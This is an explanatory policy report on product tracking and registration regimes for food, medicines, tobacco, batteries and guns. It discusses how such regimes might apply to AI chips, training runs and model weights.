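# Product tracking and registration, and its use for AI chips, model weights and training runs

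## What a tracking regime consists of

Product tracking means marking goods with codes and recording where they go, so that someone can find them later or trace their origin. Governments require it for medicines, guns, tyres and many other goods, usually to make recalls possible, collect tax or catch smugglers. It goes with registration, which is the keeping of an official list of who holds a marked item or carries out a regulated activity. Since the early 2020s, researchers and legislators have proposed tracking and registering the specialised chips that AI companies use, the very large computations that produce AI models, and the models themselves. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported chips, came close to passage in early December 2026, when the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves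 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Traceability is the usual umbrella term. GS1 (2017), the non-profit body behind the world's main barcode standards, defines it in its *Global Traceability Standard* as the ability to trace the history, application or location of an object. *Improving Global Health Supply Chains through Traceability* (Pisa and McCurdy, 2019) distinguishes tracking, which finds where a product is now, from tracing, which finds where it came from. Both matter for diversion, the movement of a legally made product to a buyer or country for which nobody authorised it. Laboratory tests cannot detect diversion, because the product is genuine and only its route is unauthorised.

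### Labels, identifiers and registers

A new car carries a label and an identifier, and it has an entry in a register. The label is the fuel-consumption sticker in the window, which is the same on every car of that model and is no longer needed once the buyer has read it. The identifier is the number on the chassis, which distinguishes that car from every other. It means nothing to the driver but becomes useful when an authority looks it up. The vehicle register links the number to a keeper's name and address, and somebody has to update it at every sale.

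Labels, identifiers and registers fail in different ways. A label fails when it is false or when nobody reads it. A thief can defeat a car's identifier by grinding it off or by copying one from another car. A register becomes inaccurate even when nobody means to deceive, because owners move house, sell for cash and scrap things without telling anyone. A register also raises a privacy question that labels and identifiers mostly avoid, because it names people.

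### The five parts

According to Pisa and McCurdy, a traceability system identifies products and captures, shares, and uses data about them. These functions suit firms and health services managing their stock. A government that wants to control who gets a product also needs a way to check whether the data are true and a penalty for people who falsify them. A full regime therefore has five parts: an identifier, a record of events, a keeper of the record, a check that the record is true, and a penalty.

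The identifier has to be unique and hard to remove. GS1's scheme combines a number for the type of product with a serial number for each item, so that factories in different countries never issue the same code twice.

The event record lists what happened to each marked item. GS1 asks firms to choose the important steps, called critical tracking events, and to record who was involved in each one, what moved, where, when and why. A regulator needs records of manufacture, sale, transfer and destruction. Destruction is easy to overlook, but if holders don't have to prove it, they can secretly sell a unit and report it scrapped.

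Some regimes record much less than this. In the lightest version that Pisa and McCurdy describe, the manufacturer registers each pack of medicine at the factory and the pharmacist scans it before handing it over, with no records in between. This catches fakes cheaply, but it cannot show where a genuine pack left the supply chain. Medicines in Kenya can change hands five to seven times before they reach a local clinic, so there may be many places to look.

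How quickly a record can be used depends on who keeps it. In a "one step up, one step down" system, each firm stores its own data and knows only its direct supplier and direct customer. An investigator has to go from firm to firm, and one bankrupt or uncooperative wholesaler can end the search. In a central system, every firm reports to a single database, often run by a government. In a networked system, firms keep their own data but others in the chain can query it. Pisa and McCurdy found that companies generally prefer to hold the data themselves, while policymakers tend to prefer a central database. Relying on the manufacturer instead often works poorly because, as GS1 points out, it typically does not know what route each item took after leaving the factory.

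The records also have to be checked against the physical goods, a step that database designers tend to underrate. Many of the statements in a record come from people with a stake in its contents. Scanning a code proves only that the code exists in the database, not that the right item is in the box, so someone has to inspect the items, though not all of them. Suppose a warehouse should hold 1,000 registered units and the owner has secretly sold 50 of them. An inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those units has about a 93% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has sold only five, the chance falls to about 23%. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching large frauds than small ones, and they are useless at an address that nobody declared.

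Penalties can be fines, prison, confiscation or exclusion from the trade. Exclusion can frighten a company more than a fine. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can deny a firm its export privileges, which makes it illegal for other businesses to take part in an export transaction with that firm.

### Batches and units

GS1 distinguishes three levels of marking. A class-level code identifies only the kind of product, a batch number identifies a group of items, such as those made at the same time, and a serial number identifies a single item. Serialisation means giving every item its own serial number.

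A recall shows the difference. Suppose a factory makes a million units in 100 batches of 10,000, and a sealing machine runs badly for an hour and spoils 1,000 units in one batch. With only class-level codes, the company cannot tell spoiled units from sound ones and has to recall all one million. With batch numbers, it recalls 10,000, of which 9,000 are fine. With serial numbers and a log of which units passed through the machine in that hour, it can recall exactly the 1,000 spoiled units, but it needs both the numbers and the log. If a contaminated ingredient had gone into the whole batch instead, serial numbers would not have narrowed the recall any further than batch numbers.

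Tracking individual units generates far more data than tracking batches. In Pisa and McCurdy's example, a pallet of 5,000 packs of medicine from one batch is one data point in a batch system and 5,000 in a unit-level system. At that rate, the factory's million units generate 200 entries each time they change hands under batch marking, and a million under unit marking. Firms can reduce the scanning by giving the pallet its own code, linking it once to everything inside, and scanning only the pallet from then on. This works as long as nobody opens the pallet and swaps the contents. Pisa and McCurdy also warn that better stock management with batch data may deliver some of the benefits at lower cost, and they call for more research on when the extra detail is worth the cost.

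The case for serial numbers is stronger when the aim is to trace diverted goods. One batch may go to dozens of distributors, so the batch number on a smuggled item can't show which of them received it, whereas a serial number can be traced to the last recorded holder.

### When cheating pays

Whether any of this changes behaviour depends on a comparison that Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. Let *g* be what a person gains by breaking the rule, *p* the probability that the authorities catch and punish the offence, and *f* the fine. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will comply if

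*p* × *f* > *g*.

US export controls, which ban certain exports or require a license for them, provide realistic numbers. BIS's *Penalties* page lists a maximum administrative fine of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Suppose a dealer holds $1 million worth of controlled goods and could earn an extra $400,000 by selling them to a forbidden buyer. The largest possible fine is $2 million, so the dealer has reason to comply only if the chance of punishment exceeds 400,000 / 2,000,000, or 20%. If the buyer offers an extra $800,000 instead, the chance must exceed 40%. Small deals are easier to deter because the fixed $374,474 maximum applies. On a $50,000 sale with a $20,000 gain, a chance of a little over 5% is enough.

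By the same arithmetic, a legislature can compensate for scarce inspectors by raising fines. A bill that Congressman Keith Self's office announced in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control Laws* (2025) would raise the maximum fine from twice to four times the transaction's value, lowering the dealer's threshold from 20% to 10%. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has told Congress that the present fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", though the existing maximum can already be large. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over exports to China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that BIS described this sum as reflecting the limit of twice the transaction's value, which implies shipments worth roughly $126 million.

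Offenders can't pay more than they own, so no fine will deter a shell company with no money. Polinsky and Shavell argue for fining offenders up to their full wealth before adding prison, and for adding it only where the harm is serious enough to justify the cost of imprisonment. Criminal violations of the US export rules carry up to 20 years in prison.

Mistakes also weaken the incentive. Suppose that, of the people investigators single out, a guilty one escapes with probability *a* and an innocent one is wrongly fined with probability *c*. A cheat then expects to lose *p*(1 − *a*)*f*, while an honest dealer expects to lose *pcf*. The deterrent is the difference between these losses, so the condition becomes *p*(1 − *a* − *c*)*f* > *g*. If *a* is 20% and *c* is 5%, *p* must be nearly 27% instead of 20% to deter the dealer with the $400,000 temptation. A register full of typing errors and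 unreported sales raises both *a* and *c*, because guilty holders can blame discrepancies on the records and careful holders can come under suspicion.

### Chips, training runs and weights

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, a computer adjusts the weights step by step until the model performs well on a large body of data. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre processors designed for training and running such models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia.

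Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second at low (8-bit) precision. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At full rated speed, which real runs do not reach, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to do that much, and ten thousand would take about two months. This is why large training runs use many chips in large buildings, and why regulators took an interest in the chips.

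So far most government action on AI chips has come through export controls. These apply to "dual-use" items, which BIS's *What is a reexport?* describes as goods, software and technologies with both commercial and military or weapons-proliferation uses. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. According to BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, the rules also cover reexport from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so a chip sold lawfully to one foreign buyer can still need a licence when that buyer passes it on. Without some form of tracking, the seller and the government may never learn of the second sale.

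A chip is the easiest of the three to trace because it is a physical object that can carry a serial number, has an owner, and occupies one place at a time. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk noted that manufacturers already put unique numbers on advanced chips and that fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a register that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction to the accounting systems for nuclear material. Without such a register, outsiders have to estimate who owns the chips and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. An effort that looked only at large sites had identified the facilities housing about 15% of them.

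Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish who is using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so even a perfect register of owners would list Microsoft or Amazon when the user was OpenAI or Anthropic. Nor would it show whether a company with 100,000 chips was training one enormous model or serving older models to millions of customers.

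A training run is difficult to track because it is an event and has no surface on which to put a number. An authority can issue a registration number for a run only if the developer or the cloud company reports it, so the record starts as the company's own declaration. An inspector who arrives a month after the run ends will find the same chips doing something else, and has to rely on logs, saved stages of the computation and the weights that the run produced.

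Model weights break an assumption behind all ordinary tracking. GS1 explains that serial numbers are useful because a serialised object "can only exist in one place at any point in time" and so leaves a single path through the supply chain, but a file can be in many places at once. Someone who steals a copy leaves the original where it was, so the stock check that exposed the dishonest warehouse owner would show nothing missing. A serial number on the file works like a batch number because identical copies all carry it. It can show which model leaked, but not which holder leaked it unless the developer gives each recipient a slightly different version. Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, either. Export law can cover electronic transfers, since BIS's *Part 734* counts a transmission from one foreign country to another as a reexport, just as it does a shipment, but no physical goods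 pass through customs during an electronic transfer.

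## Labels and serial codes on food, medicines and cigarettes

Toys in the United States carry batch codes, and salad there is supposed to carry them from 2028. Most prescription medicines in the United States and the European Union have a unique number on every pack, as do cigarettes in the EU. A batch code is usually enough to find contaminated lettuce, but fake and smuggled packs are mixed in with legitimate ones, which is why governments required a number on each pack.

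### Tracking labels on children's products

Section 103 of the US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires permanent "tracking labels" on children's products. The requirement applies to goods made after August 14, 2009, according to a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CPSC Unanimously Approves Policy Statement On Tracking Labels Requirement for Children's Products* (2009). A label must let the reader identify the maker, importer or private labeller, the place and date of production, and details such as a batch or run number. The regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), lets firms put this information in code as long as the buyer knows whom to ask for an explanation.

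The label helps identify products in a recall. If one production run of a toy train has lead in its paint, parents and shops can check the labels to see whether their trains came from that run. If the fault lies in a component, the labels may also help the company find other products that contain it. But there is no record of who bought the trains, so the company still has to reach parents through notices and news reports.

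Checks are light, since CPSC does not require an outside laboratory to assess the label and the safety certificate for a children's product need not mention it. Domestic manufacturers and importers are responsible for compliance. Leaving the label off is a prohibited act under the Consumer Product Safety Act, with civil fines of up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. CPSC maintains that the labels raise response rates to recalls but cites no figures in its guidance. A fair test would compare return rates for recalled toys made shortly before and shortly after August 2009, though the other safety rules in the same Act would complicate the comparison.

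### Lot codes on food

Under a 2002 law, many US food firms have had to record their direct suppliers and customers. Farms and restaurants were exempt, which left gaps at both ends of the chain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) gives a simplified example of how investigators use these records. People fall ill after eating food from two restaurants and a grocery store, supplied by a total of 15 growers, packers and distributors. Investigators trace each outlet's purchases back, one supplier at a time, until all three trails lead to the same packer. When the Institute of Food Technologists ran mock investigations for the government in 2011 and 2012, using tomatoes and processed foods, differences in vocabulary and record-keeping made the common source hard to find.

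Section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act, enacted in 2011, required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to mandate better records for high-risk foods. The resulting Food Traceability Rule, published in November 2022, covers leafy greens, melons, many cheeses, eggs, nut butters and much seafood. FDA estimated that the rule would apply to more than 323,000 American businesses.

FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* relies on a traceability lot code. For example, the firm that first packs a case of iceberg lettuce assigns the code, and later firms have to record the same code whenever they ship or receive the case. A processor that shreds the lettuce assigns a new code and keeps records linking it to the old one. The rule lists seven events that need a record, from harvest and cooling to shipping and receipt. Firms also have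 to identify the place that assigned the code. At a public meeting in June, FDA (2026) explained that the code and this location would let its investigators go straight to the points where contamination might have occurred, without visiting every distributor in between.

The lot is the smallest unit marked, because Congress prohibited FDA from requiring firms to track individual cases. Firms keep the records themselves and, in an outbreak, have 24 hours to send FDA a sortable spreadsheet. In 2022, FDA began building a system to receive and analyse such data. It had not established one as of January 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office report that the Congressional Research Service cites.

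FDA expects to share inspections with state agencies. Failing to keep the records is a prohibited act, except for farms, and FDA can refuse imported food for the same reason. Many small producers are exempt. FDA estimates that the exemptions apply to 63% of produce farms, which account for only about 1% of covered produce sales, and to 98% of egg producers, which account for a similar share of egg sales. Restaurants and shops that sell up to $250,000 of food a year are also exempt. In October, FDA proposed not to enforce the rule against those selling up to $1 million, according to National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Enforcement Discretion for Small Retailers and Restaurants* (2026).

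Nobody has had to comply yet. The original compliance date was January 20, 2026, but FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) proposed moving it to July 20, 2028, and in November 2025 Congress barred the agency from spending that year's money on enforcement before then. Congress also told FDA to consider "flexibilities" in the lot-code requirement. Whether that instruction continues depends on the funding bill that must replace the current stopgap by December 11, 2026. Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, argues that the lot code is the only part of the rule that speeds up an investigation, so relaxing it would remove the public benefit while firms still had to do the paperwork. A House committee has asked for four pilot projects to test this by tracing food without lot codes from restaurants, shops and their warehouses.

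Between March 9 and April 1, 2026, FDA asked 15 volunteer companies for their records on a specific product over a few days, to test how ready firms are. FDA (2026) reported that most replied within 24 hours. But according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Traceability Rule Readiness Exercises Reveal Supply Chain Coordination Matters More* (2026), only 40% of participants (about six) had the correct lot code for every step they performed, and 27% (about four) had complete information on where the code came from. Companies that volunteer for such a test, and can bring their software suppliers along, are probably better prepared than the average distributor.

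An outbreak in the summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much time better records might save. *Investigation Update* (2026), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports 12,883 confirmed infections with the parasite *Cyclospora* in 21 states, linked to iceberg lettuce from one processor in Mexico. The first illnesses began on June 14, and the first public update came on July 14. On July 17, CDC announced that FDA's tracing had converged on the processor, which recalled its lettuce the same day. At the peak, before the recall, more than 1,000 infections occurred in a single day, so finding the source even a day sooner could have prevented many infections.

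Marler, a lawyer who represents many of the victims, attributes much of the delay to missing lot codes between the packer and the restaurants. That is plausible but hard to verify, because records cannot speed up every stage. People have to fall ill, see a doctor and get a test, and CDC allows up to six weeks after symptoms begin for a case to reach it. Lot codes might have helped more by narrowing the recall, which covered all of the processor's iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. But Taylor Fresh Foods' recall notice gives June 29 as the first distribution date for the shredded lettuce, two weeks after the first illnesses, so the earliest victims had presumably eaten from shipments that were gone by the time of the recall.

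In earlier investigations, FDA took two weeks to find the source of an *E. coli* outbreak in spinach in 2006 and four months for one in romaine lettuce in 2018, according to Pisa and McCurdy. These times make a poor baseline, because an outbreak concentrated in one restaurant chain is easier to trace than one spread over hundreds of shops. Congress ordered an evaluation of the rule's costs and benefits, but it was due in January 2024, a year after the rule took effect, and there was no compliance to evaluate at that point.

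### A medicine pack in the United States

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act, passed in 2013, requires each pack of most prescription medicines to have its own identifier. The manufacturer of a bottle of tablets prints a two-dimensional barcode on it containing the product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. When it sells the bottle to a wholesaler, it sends an electronic record with these details, the names of both parties and the date, along with a statement that the sale complies with the law. The wholesaler does the same when it sells to a pharmacy. The pharmacy does not have to send a record when it dispenses the medicine to a patient, because the Act does not count dispensing as a transaction.

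Each firm keeps its own records for six years, and there is no central database. The Act requires manufacturers and wholesalers to answer an official request within one business day, and pharmacies within two.

A pharmacy must check packs with their manufacturer only when it suspects a problem, and then only three packs or 10% of the suspect stock, whichever is more. If five packs in a suspect delivery of 100 are fakes with invented serial numbers, checking ten at random will find at least one of them about 42% of the time. Wholesalers must verify every pack of returned medicine before they resell it. A firm must notify FDA within 24 hours of establishing that a medicine is fake, stolen or diverted.

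FDA and state authorities both carry out inspections. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to three years if the offender meant to defraud, and states can withdraw the licence that a wholesaler or pharmacy needs to trade. The Act called for electronic tracing of individual packs by November 27, 2023, but, as with food, the deadline slipped. FDA put off enforcement for a year and then granted further exemptions, until May 27, 2025 for manufacturers, August 27, 2025 for wholesalers and November 27, 2025 for larger pharmacies. It gave small pharmacies until November 27, 2026.

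The full chain has therefore barely begun operating, and a before-and-after comparison of fake medicines or recall times would mean little yet. A case from before the changeover shows why it mattered. In January 2022 the drug company Gilead disclosed that distributors had sold about 85,000 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines over two years. Many were genuine Gilead bottles that someone had refilled, in some cases with an antipsychotic, and resealed. They came with forged papers tracing the sales back to Gilead. At that time, a medicine's documents identified its lot but not the individual bottle, so a forger needed only a plausible lot number and a list of plausible companies. With serial numbers in the records, Gilead can look up which customer bought a particular bottle and compare that with the seller's account, but only if someone asks it to check.

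### A medicine pack in Europe

The European system relies mainly on a check at the pharmacy. Directive 2011/62/EU, on falsified medicines, and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161 require a unique code and a tamper-evident seal on most prescription medicines. These requirements have applied since February 9, 2019, except in Italy and Greece, which already had national schemes and could wait until February 9, 2025.

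The manufacturer uploads the code of each pack to a European hub, which forwards it to the national databases of the countries where the pack is meant for sale. The pharmacist scans the barcode at the counter. If the database lists the code as active, the system cancels it and the pharmacist hands over the medicine. An alert appears if the code is unknown or already cancelled, or if the manufacturer has reported the pack stolen or recalled its batch. The Regulation requires the system to answer at least 95% of queries within 300 milliseconds. Wholesalers scan only the riskier packs, such as returns and stock that came from neither the manufacturer nor its appointed distributor.

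Serial numbers have to be hard to guess, with a chance of success below 1 in 10,000. If a counterfeiter printed invented numbers on 5,000 boxes, fewer than 0.5 would be valid on average. Copying one genuine code onto all 5,000 would get at most one box through, because the first scan cancels the code. The counterfeiter's best option is to copy 5,000 different codes from genuine packs. A fake then passes if a pharmacy scans it before the original is scanned. If either is equally likely to be scanned first, about 2,500 fakes would reach patients without an alert, and the alerts would appear later, when the genuine packs are scanned. The system would therefore reveal an operation of this size, but only after some patients had received fakes.

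The European and American systems each miss some crimes that the other can catch. A fake with an invented serial number will fail the European scan, but an American pharmacy can accept it with forged records that match the label and never check with the manufacturer. If a hospital employee steals boxes of genuine medicine and sells them to a dishonest wholesaler, their codes may still be active in the European database, and a pharmacy can dispense them without an alert. Under the American rules, the wholesaler would need a purchase record from an authorised seller, and an investigator could compare the wholesaler's account with the manufacturer's sales. Neither system detects packs sold in street markets or through illegal websites.

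False alerts have been the main practical difficulty in Europe. They can occur when a pharmacist scans the same box twice, a manufacturer forgets to upload a batch, or a scanner with the wrong keyboard setting garbles the letters in a code. If one scan in 2,000 gave a false alert and one pack in a million were fake, scanning ten million packs would produce about 5,000 false alerts and at most ten real ones, so no more than about one alert in 500 would be real. Staff who see that many false alarms will start to assume that the next one is false too. To deal with this, Ireland started with a "use and learn" period, in which pharmacies could supply medicines despite an alert.

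National medicines authorities supervise the system, and each country sets its own penalties. The Directive also ordered the European Commission to report, within five years of the start, on trends in falsified medicines and on how much the codes had helped. Their effect is difficult to measure, and there is still no good estimate of how many falsified packs the system has kept from patients. Fakes were already rare in European pharmacies, and a falling alert rate mostly means that companies are uploading cleaner data. Italy and Greece joined six years late, but their older schemes would make a comparison with other countries unclear.

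### A cigarette pack in the European Union

Cigarette makers, unlike most medicine makers, may gain from the crime that tracking is meant to prevent. Pharmaceutical companies lose sales to counterfeiters, and the EU lets them run and pay for the medicines databases under official supervision. A tobacco company earns the same from a sale whether the buyer pays the tax or smuggles the cigarettes, and Tobacco Tactics' *Track and Trace*, a reference page on the industry, describes overwhelming evidence that companies took part in smuggling their own products. AI chip makers are closer to tobacco companies in this respect, because they also earn money from chips that are smuggled.

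EU law therefore bars tobacco manufacturers from issuing their own codes. Directive 2014/40/EU set the principle, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574 contains the details. The system began on May 20, 2019 for cigarettes and hand-rolling tobacco and on May 20, 2024 for other tobacco products. Each member state appoints an ID issuer, which must be independent of the industry and must have earned less than 10% of its turnover from the tobacco sector over the previous two years.

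A factory that wants to make cigarettes for the Polish market sends the ID issuer a request naming the factory, the machine, the product, the country of intended sale and the planned shipment route. The issuer returns a set of serial codes, which expire if the factory does not use them within six months. The machine prints one code on each pack and adds the time of production. An independent company must install a separate device that records this process in a video or log, which the factory cannot alter afterwards. Without that device, a factory could run the machine for an extra hour and leave those packs out of the record.

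The factory then links the packs to the codes on their cartons, cases and pallets. From then on, the factory and each wholesaler report every arrival and departure, and a firm that splits up a pallet must record the new grouping. Companies also upload orders, invoices and payment records, so an investigator can see who paid for a shipment as well as who received it. The reports stop with the delivery to the first retail outlet, and shops do not scan packs when they sell them.

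Every manufacturer must hire an independent company to store its product data in a primary repository. A central database, the secondary repository, holds a copy of all the data. Wholesalers send their reports to the central system, which forwards them to the right primary repository. National authorities and the Commission can search all the records, so an officer who finds Polish packs in a Dublin warehouse can see which firm last reported having them.

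A counterfeiter could copy a valid code from a real cigarette pack. Pharmacies would detect a copied medicine code when it was scanned a second time, but shops that sell cigarettes do not scan packs to cancel their codes. The EU therefore relies on a security feature to identify fakes. Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/576 requires each pack to carry at least five kinds of authentication element, some visible to buyers and others that only an inspector with special equipment can find. At least one must come from a supplier independent of the tobacco industry.

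Customs, tax and consumer-protection officers carry out the inspections, depending on the country, and national law sets the penalties. The Directive suggests that a fine for an intentional breach may be large enough to offset the financial gain. A fine that only matches the gain is too low if the offender might escape punishment, by the deterrence arithmetic in the previous section. Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU, and its tax authority has been able to impose penalties of up to £10,000 since July 2023. If the chance of punishment is 20%, a £10,000 fine alone would deter only breaches that gain the offender less than £2,000. The authority can also deactivate a trader's identification code, which stops the trader from buying tobacco lawfully. This is probably the greater threat to an established shop.

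The effect of serial codes on cigarette smuggling is hard to measure. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, reported helping to seize 531 million illicit cigarettes in 2022 and 616 million in 2023. The increase may reflect more smuggling, better intelligence or a few large raids, and many seized cigarettes were made in illegal factories and never had codes. Tax revenue is also an unclear measure, because governments keep raising tobacco taxes while people smoke less.

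There is no reliable estimate of how much smuggling the system has prevented. Researchers can estimate the illicit share of the market by collecting discarded packs from streets and bins, but a foreign pack may have been bought legally on a trip abroad. Tobacco companies have sponsored KPMG's surveys, the best-known series of this kind in Europe. The effect of the codes would be hard to isolate even with independent surveys, because every EU country introduced them on the same day.

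### Joining national tobacco systems

Cigarettes often leave the country whose system recorded them. The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a treaty under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, is meant to solve this without a single world database. Under Article 8, each party controls a tracking system for tobacco made in or imported into its territory. Packs must carry secure markings that can be used to find the date and place of manufacture, the machine that made them, the first customer, the intended market and the planned route.

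The national systems connect through a global information-sharing point at the treaty's secretariat. If customs officers in one country find a container of cigarettes from another, they can scan a pack and send a query through the sharing point to the country of manufacture. The answer should show who first bought the cigarettes and where they were supposed to go. If the intended market was a third country, officers there can look for the stage at which the container was diverted. This works only if the country of manufacture has a functioning system and is willing to answer.

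According to Tobacco Tactics, the treaty aimed to have the global regime working for cigarettes by September 2023 and allowed ten years for other tobacco products. Many parties still had no national system to connect by then. The treaty leaves inspections and penalties to each country, but it forbids governments to delegate their tracking duties to the tobacco industry and requires officials to deal with companies only as far as strictly necessary. Companies have tried to get around this rule by promoting their own coding technology. The regime's effect on smuggling worldwide cannot be measured without a complete network.

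### Digital product passports

The EU now wants to apply similar methods to ordinary goods, for environmental reasons. Its Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation, (EU) 2024/1781, in force since July 18, 2024, provides for a digital product passport, a set of data that people can open by scanning a code on a product. Separate rules for each product group will determine whether a passport describes a model, a batch or a single item. The maker or importer looks after the data, and an independent provider keeps a backup. The Regulation gave the Commission until July 19, 2026 to set up a central registry of passport identifiers that customs officers can use to check imports.

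The first passports will be for batteries. Article 77 of the Batteries Regulation, (EU) 2023/1542, requires them from February 18, 2027 for the batteries of electric cars and of light vehicles such as electric bicycles, and for industrial batteries above 2 kilowatt-hours. Each battery will have its own passport, reached through a QR code. Anyone will be able to read about the battery's chemistry, carbon footprint and recycled content, and repairers and recyclers will also be able to see how to take it apart. Only the authorities and the bodies that certify batteries will have access to test reports. National market surveillance authorities will enforce the rules, with penalties under national law. There will be no results to judge before 2027.

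A battery passport continues through years of use, whereas a medicine code is finished when the patient gets the box. The passport includes the battery's condition, the number of charging cycles and events such as accidents. If a company turns an old car battery into storage for solar power, it has to create a new passport linked to the original. The passport ends when the battery has been recycled. Because a battery reported as recycled may have been exported instead, inspectors would need to compare recyclers' claims with the material that came out of the plant. The passport would not help them find the last owner, because the Regulation does not require it to name one.

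## Owner registers for guns, tyres, child seats and phones

Some registers do name the owner and are supposed to stay useful for years after the sale. Getting the owner's name into the record is hard, and so is correcting it when the product changes hands. American law makes gun dealers record the buyer's name, but for child seats and many tyres it leaves this to the buyer. Federal law makes nobody responsible for updating the record when an ordinary gun changes hands. Phones are easier to follow because they transmit an identity number when they connect to a network.

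### Tracing a gun

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires American manufacturers and importers to put a serial number and their own name on every gun. Each licensed business that handles the gun must log where it came from and where it went. The customer fills in Form 4473, which the dealer keeps. The system is "one step up, one step down", like the one for food, but its records end with a named customer.

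*National Tracing Center* (2023), from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), describes how police trace a pistol found at the scene of a shooting. They send its description to ATF's tracing centre, usually through a website. Staff check the description first, because about 30% of requests misidentify the gun, and they can correct most of the mistakes. Then they search ATF's existing data for a shortcut. For example, dealers must report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, and such a report can identify the buyer at once. ATF used these reports to complete about 7% of the traces requested in 2021.

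If there is no shortcut, staff ask the manufacturer which wholesaler received the pistol, ask the wholesaler which shop received it, and ask the shop for the form. Each business has 24 hours to answer. A successful trace involves 3.5 licensed businesses on average, according to ATF (2025).

Gun traces often lead to a shop that has closed. A gun business that closes without a successor has 30 days to send its records to ATF, which scans them. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) puts the archive at about 1.3 billion images in June 2025, with 6.8 million more records arriving every month. ATF staff used the archive to complete 44% of the traces requested in 2021.

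Some large manufacturers and wholesalers have sped up gun tracing by joining NTC Connect, a voluntary scheme. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), tracing staff enter a serial number in the company's electronic records and get back the matching sale. They cannot search for anything else, and the data stay with the company.

### The ban on a federal register

A central database of sales would replace most of these steps with a single search, but Congress has repeatedly forbidden one. When the Carter administration wanted dealers to report their sales every quarter, Congress responded by barring ATF from spending money on centralising dealers' records, first in the budget for 1979 and permanently from 2012. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 went further by prohibiting any new rule that would move dealers' records to a government facility or set up a registration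 system for guns, their owners or their sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024). Tracing is legal because ATF may still ask about a particular gun during a criminal investigation.

Another budget clause stops ATF from searching closed dealers' records electronically by a person's name, so ATF stores them as images whose text a computer cannot search. *Firearms* (Cohen and Long, 2025) dates the clause to the 1997 spending act. Staff can look for a serial number but cannot list every gun a given person has bought. Congress's auditors examined the archive in 2016 and found that it complied with the bans, although they raised problems with some of ATF's other systems.

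Supporters of the ban fear that a government with a list of owners could use it to confiscate their guns. ATF replies that it keeps the archive for criminal investigations and cannot search it by name. The fear still affects policy. Dealers had to keep their sales records permanently until 1985. From then until 2022 they had to keep each record for 20 years, and since 2022 they have again had to keep them permanently. In May 2026 ATF proposed going back to a limit of 20 or 30 years and, for the first time, destroying old records in its own archive. It said this was partly to ease concern about a register.

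In fiscal 2024, 49,920 successful traces used records more than 20 years old, about 11% of the total. Roughly 20,500 of them would still be possible under a 30-year limit. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article on a site run by the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) objects that more than 50,000 traces in 2025 relied on closed dealers' records of that age. Fewer traces than that would probably be lost at first, because the limit for the archive would run from the day ATF received a record. If a dealer sold a gun in 1995 and closed in 2015, ATF could keep the record until 2035. Gun makers and dealers still in business could discard their records sooner, though, and a gap in a maker's sales records can stop a trace at the first step.

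The United States has a federal register for a small class of weapons. Since 1934, owners of machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled shotguns have had to register them, and the register also covers transfers between private people. ATF processed registrations covering 5.8 million such weapons in fiscal 2025, according to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. The lack of a similar register for ordinary pistols and rifles is therefore a political choice and has little to do with technical limits.

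Congress has also restricted how ATF may use trace results. Under the Tiahrt Amendments, a series of budget clauses that began in 2003, ATF can give trace data on individual guns only to police, prosecutors and national security agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) notes that the limit holds even when a court in a civil case demands the data. A city that sues a shop because many crime guns came from it cannot use ATF's traces as evidence. Supporters of the limit say that releasing the data could expose ongoing investigations.

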